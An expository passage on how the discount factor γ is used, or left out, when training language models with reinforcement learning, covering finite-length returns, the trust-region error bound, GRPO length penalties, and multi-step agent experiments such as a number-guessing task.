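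A response has a finite length, so the return is finite without discounting. With γ = 1, a correct answer earns the same reward however long the response is, whereas with γ = 0.999 a reward of 1 would be worth 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 after 5,000. If training stops every response at a fixed token limit, rewards have full weight up to the limit and none after it, as for the contractor with a deadline. The model's state is the text so far, which never repeats and shows how many tokens have passed, so the state doesn't have to include a separate clock.

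Much of the theory behind these methods still assumes that γ is below 1. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) examines trust region policy optimisation, a method that limits how much each update can change a policy. The method's guarantee of improvement depends on an error bound proportional to 4γ/(1 − γ)². This factor is 360 at γ = 0.9, 39,600 at γ = 0.99 and infinite at γ = 1, so the classical guarantee gives no useful bound for language models trained without discounting. Lee and Ryu (2025) provide a separate analysis for γ = 1 in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*.

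A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. It normally has no discount, but according to *Learning When to Think* (2026), several recent methods add one to discourage long responses. One multiplies the reward by γ to the power of the number of reasoning tokens. *Learning When to Think* uses a different discount for each mode of reasoning. In these methods, γ sets how much a longer response reduces the reward, and time is measured in tokens, not hours or days.

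Discounting is more common when a model acts over many steps. In *GEM* (2025), a small language model guessed a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether to go higher or lower. With lower discount factors, training led it towards binary search, which needs the fewest guesses. *GROW* (2026), which trains agents that process images as well as text, treats the discount factor γ as an adjustable setting and lists 0.995 for one of its comparison runs. At that value, an action's credit for eventual success halves with every 138 steps between them.

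*Learning Without Critics?* (2025) suggests why practice differs. It applied GRPO to standard control problems and found that high discount factors worked well mainly where episodes could end early, because episode length then helps distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Where episodes did not end early, a moderate γ of 0.9 helped the algorithm identify which actions led to the reward.
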